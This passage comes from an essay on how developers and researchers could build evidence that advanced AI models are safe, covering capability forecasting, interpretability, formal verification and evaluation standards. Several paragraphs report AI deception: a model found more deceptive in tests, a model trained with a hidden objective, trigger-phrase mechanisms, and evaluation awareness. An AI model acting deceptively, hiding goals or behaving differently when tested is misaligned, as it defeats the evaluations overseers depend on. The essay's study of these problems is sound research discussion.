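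Developers can forecast perplexity well, but it is only distantly related to whether a model will act dangerously. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values would be hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore present very different risks. Outsiders also can't check the values that OpenAI has published, because these come from the company's internal code.

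A trend in ability is also a poor guide to a trend in behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. This was sensible, but smaller runs are a guide to the larger one only if behaviour doesn't change with scale. To test whether it does, developers could publish forecasts of specific kinds of misbehaviour before each large run and compare them with the results.

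### Explaining behaviour from the inside

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. If they understood the mechanism behind a behaviour, they could predict when it would continue and when it would change. An engineer who knows how a thermostat works doesn't need to test it at every temperature. For a safety case, the explanation would have to be complete enough to rule out a second mechanism that takes over in untested situations.

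The most complete explanations so far are of very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained such a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used only 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, and the network eventually learned to answer the rest correctly too. They found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation, much as one can add hours on a clock. This explains why it succeeds on pairs that were not in its training data, where a network that had memorised its examples would fail.

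Researchers can sometimes turn such an explanation into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small networks that pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list establishes its accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical as lists grow. The researchers used their understanding of the networks to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. The better they understood a network, the higher the accuracy they could prove. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby ask for, since the explanation connects measurements of a network to a claim about untested inputs.

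The same experiment shows why the method is hard to extend to larger networks. An explanation usually leaves out many small effects that seem to have no pattern. To prove anything, the researchers had to assume that these effects could all add up in the worst direction, which weakened the guarantee. A network with billions of weights has far more of these effects.

Researchers have had some success with large models when they looked for something specific. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. Four teams are a small sample, though, and they knew there was something to find. The successful teams also searched the training data, so one can't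 credit their result to interpretability alone.

A search of this kind is weaker evidence when it finds nothing. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its method of tracing a model's reasoning gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. A tester who uses such a method and sees no sign of deception may have missed deception in the part that the method doesn't explain. Internal evidence still has one advantage over tests of behaviour. A mechanism that responds to a secret phrase exists in the model's weights even if no tester types the phrase, so a better method could find it.

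Interpretability could also help with evaluation awareness. Researchers have changed models' behaviour by suppressing internal activity associated with this awareness, but they would need to show that they had suppressed all of that activity and nothing else.

### Proving safety within a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes much stronger evidence. The developer would need three things:

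- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system satisfies the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Suppose a company wants to use a robot in a warehouse. The specification is that the robot must not hit anyone. The world model describes how the robot brakes and how people move, and includes the assumption that nobody moves faster than three metres per second. The verifier proves that the probability of a collision is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Unlike a test, the proof covers every position of the robot and every route a person might take at up to that speed.

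But someone may ride a scooter through the warehouse. If a person breaks the speed assumption once in 100,000 hours, and nobody knows what the robot does then, the limit on the collision rate rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The proof is still valid, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the world model. To support the original figure, the company would need evidence that its assumptions fail less than once in a billion hours. Statistical testing has the same problem when it is used to show ultrahigh reliability.

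The specification can also be wrong. A robot that stops whenever someone comes near will satisfy the rule against collisions, but it may block a fire exit. Engineers can add a rule about exits only after they have thought of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system: describing the environment, setting safety requirements, and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, the validation of requirements or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult parts and the most likely to fail. The 737 MAX crashes support this view.

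Andrew Dickson made a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and someone has to show that the symbols accurately describe the physical world. He doubts that anyone can do this for the threats that worry people most. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a precise model of its effects on the human body. His objection is much weaker where a designer controls the surroundings. The warehouse company can ban scooters, and a computer system consists largely of parts that people have already specified.

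The best results in formal verification come from such artificial settings. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the central part of an operating system, behaves as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, and it assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates code for the machine, worked correctly. The best-known proofs about trained networks, those for ACAS Xu, covered only very small networks.

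A large model could propose a plan or write a program, along with a proof that the plan or program is safe, and a small, conventional program could check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore don't need to prove things about every weight of the model. This resembles run-time assurance, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. It would work best for products such as software for a power grid controller, where people can state what the product must never do. Nobody has a list of such rules for a general-purpose assistant, and writing a mathematical definition of a harmful conversation is itself much of the problem.

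### Building an evaluation science

All of these methods require researchers to agree on what to measure. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should learn how to do this from the social sciences, which have long had to measure disputed concepts. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often fail to explicitly define broad concepts in measurable terms. Because this work is slow and demanding, the paper tests whether AI tools could help with it.

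Misinformation is a good example of what this step involves. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three questions. Testers can learn whether a model's statements are true by checking its answers. They have to study people using the model to learn whether people believe the false statements, and study the media and networks that carry those statements to learn how far they spread. A test of factual accuracy answers only the first question, so a model could do well on it and still cause more harm than one that makes frequent but obvious mistakes.

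Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from other industries: tests should measure performance in real use, researchers should keep improving them, and the field needs institutions to support this work. They report that by the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Their main practical proposal is to compare test results with what happens after release and use the differences to correct the tests. For example, if a model writes programs that pass every test but customers often misunderstand and misuse them, the developer should also test whether people can understand the code.

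Similarly, an American database of medical device problems showed that some devices worked less well for certain racial groups, which led regulators to issue new guidance on whom companies should include in trials. The regulators could do this because they had both the reports and the authority to change what companies had to test, whereas testers outside AI companies usually have neither.

Researchers also need money to run the experiments that would check a theory of evaluation. Older tests could run on a laptop in a few hours, but running Stanford's HELM, a large collection of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on powerful processors for the others. Large AI companies can easily afford this, but many academic groups can't. Experiments to check a theory would probably cost far more, because they would have to follow models for months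 after release and include studies of real users.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international technical standards, developed through the network of government AI institutes. The company said the standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models, and the industry had yet to agree on basic standards for independent assessment. The same month, thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027.

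Common standards would help researchers check theories by letting them compare results from different companies. But a standards body can agree on a test before anyone knows whether it predicts harm, and companies may then optimise their models for it. Weidinger and colleagues propose comparing test results with later experience, which would guard against this if companies gave independent researchers the data. The standards body could make sharing that data a condition of using a test in a safety case.

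Researchers could supply each missing link with results that others can check:

| Missing link | Result that would supply it |
|---|---|
| From a broad concept to a score | Independent teams define and measure the same property, their scores agree, and models with worse scores cause more harm in use |
| From tested tasks to new ones | Predictions made in advance hold for tasks from unfamiliar fields, including at success rates above 99.9 percent |
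| From today's model to the next | Published forecasts of misbehaviour hold for several generations, including after a change in training methods |
| From behaviour in tests to behaviour elsewhere | An explanation of the model's internal mechanism correctly predicts when its behaviour will change, in situations the researchers did not use to find it |
| From a proof to the physical world | Records of use show that the assumptions in the world model fail no more often than the safety target allows |
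| From a specification to safety | Independent hazard analyses and later incidents reveal very few dangers that the specification missed |
| From separate arguments to overall confidence | Claims that reviewers hold with 95 percent confidence turn out to be true about 95 percent of the time |
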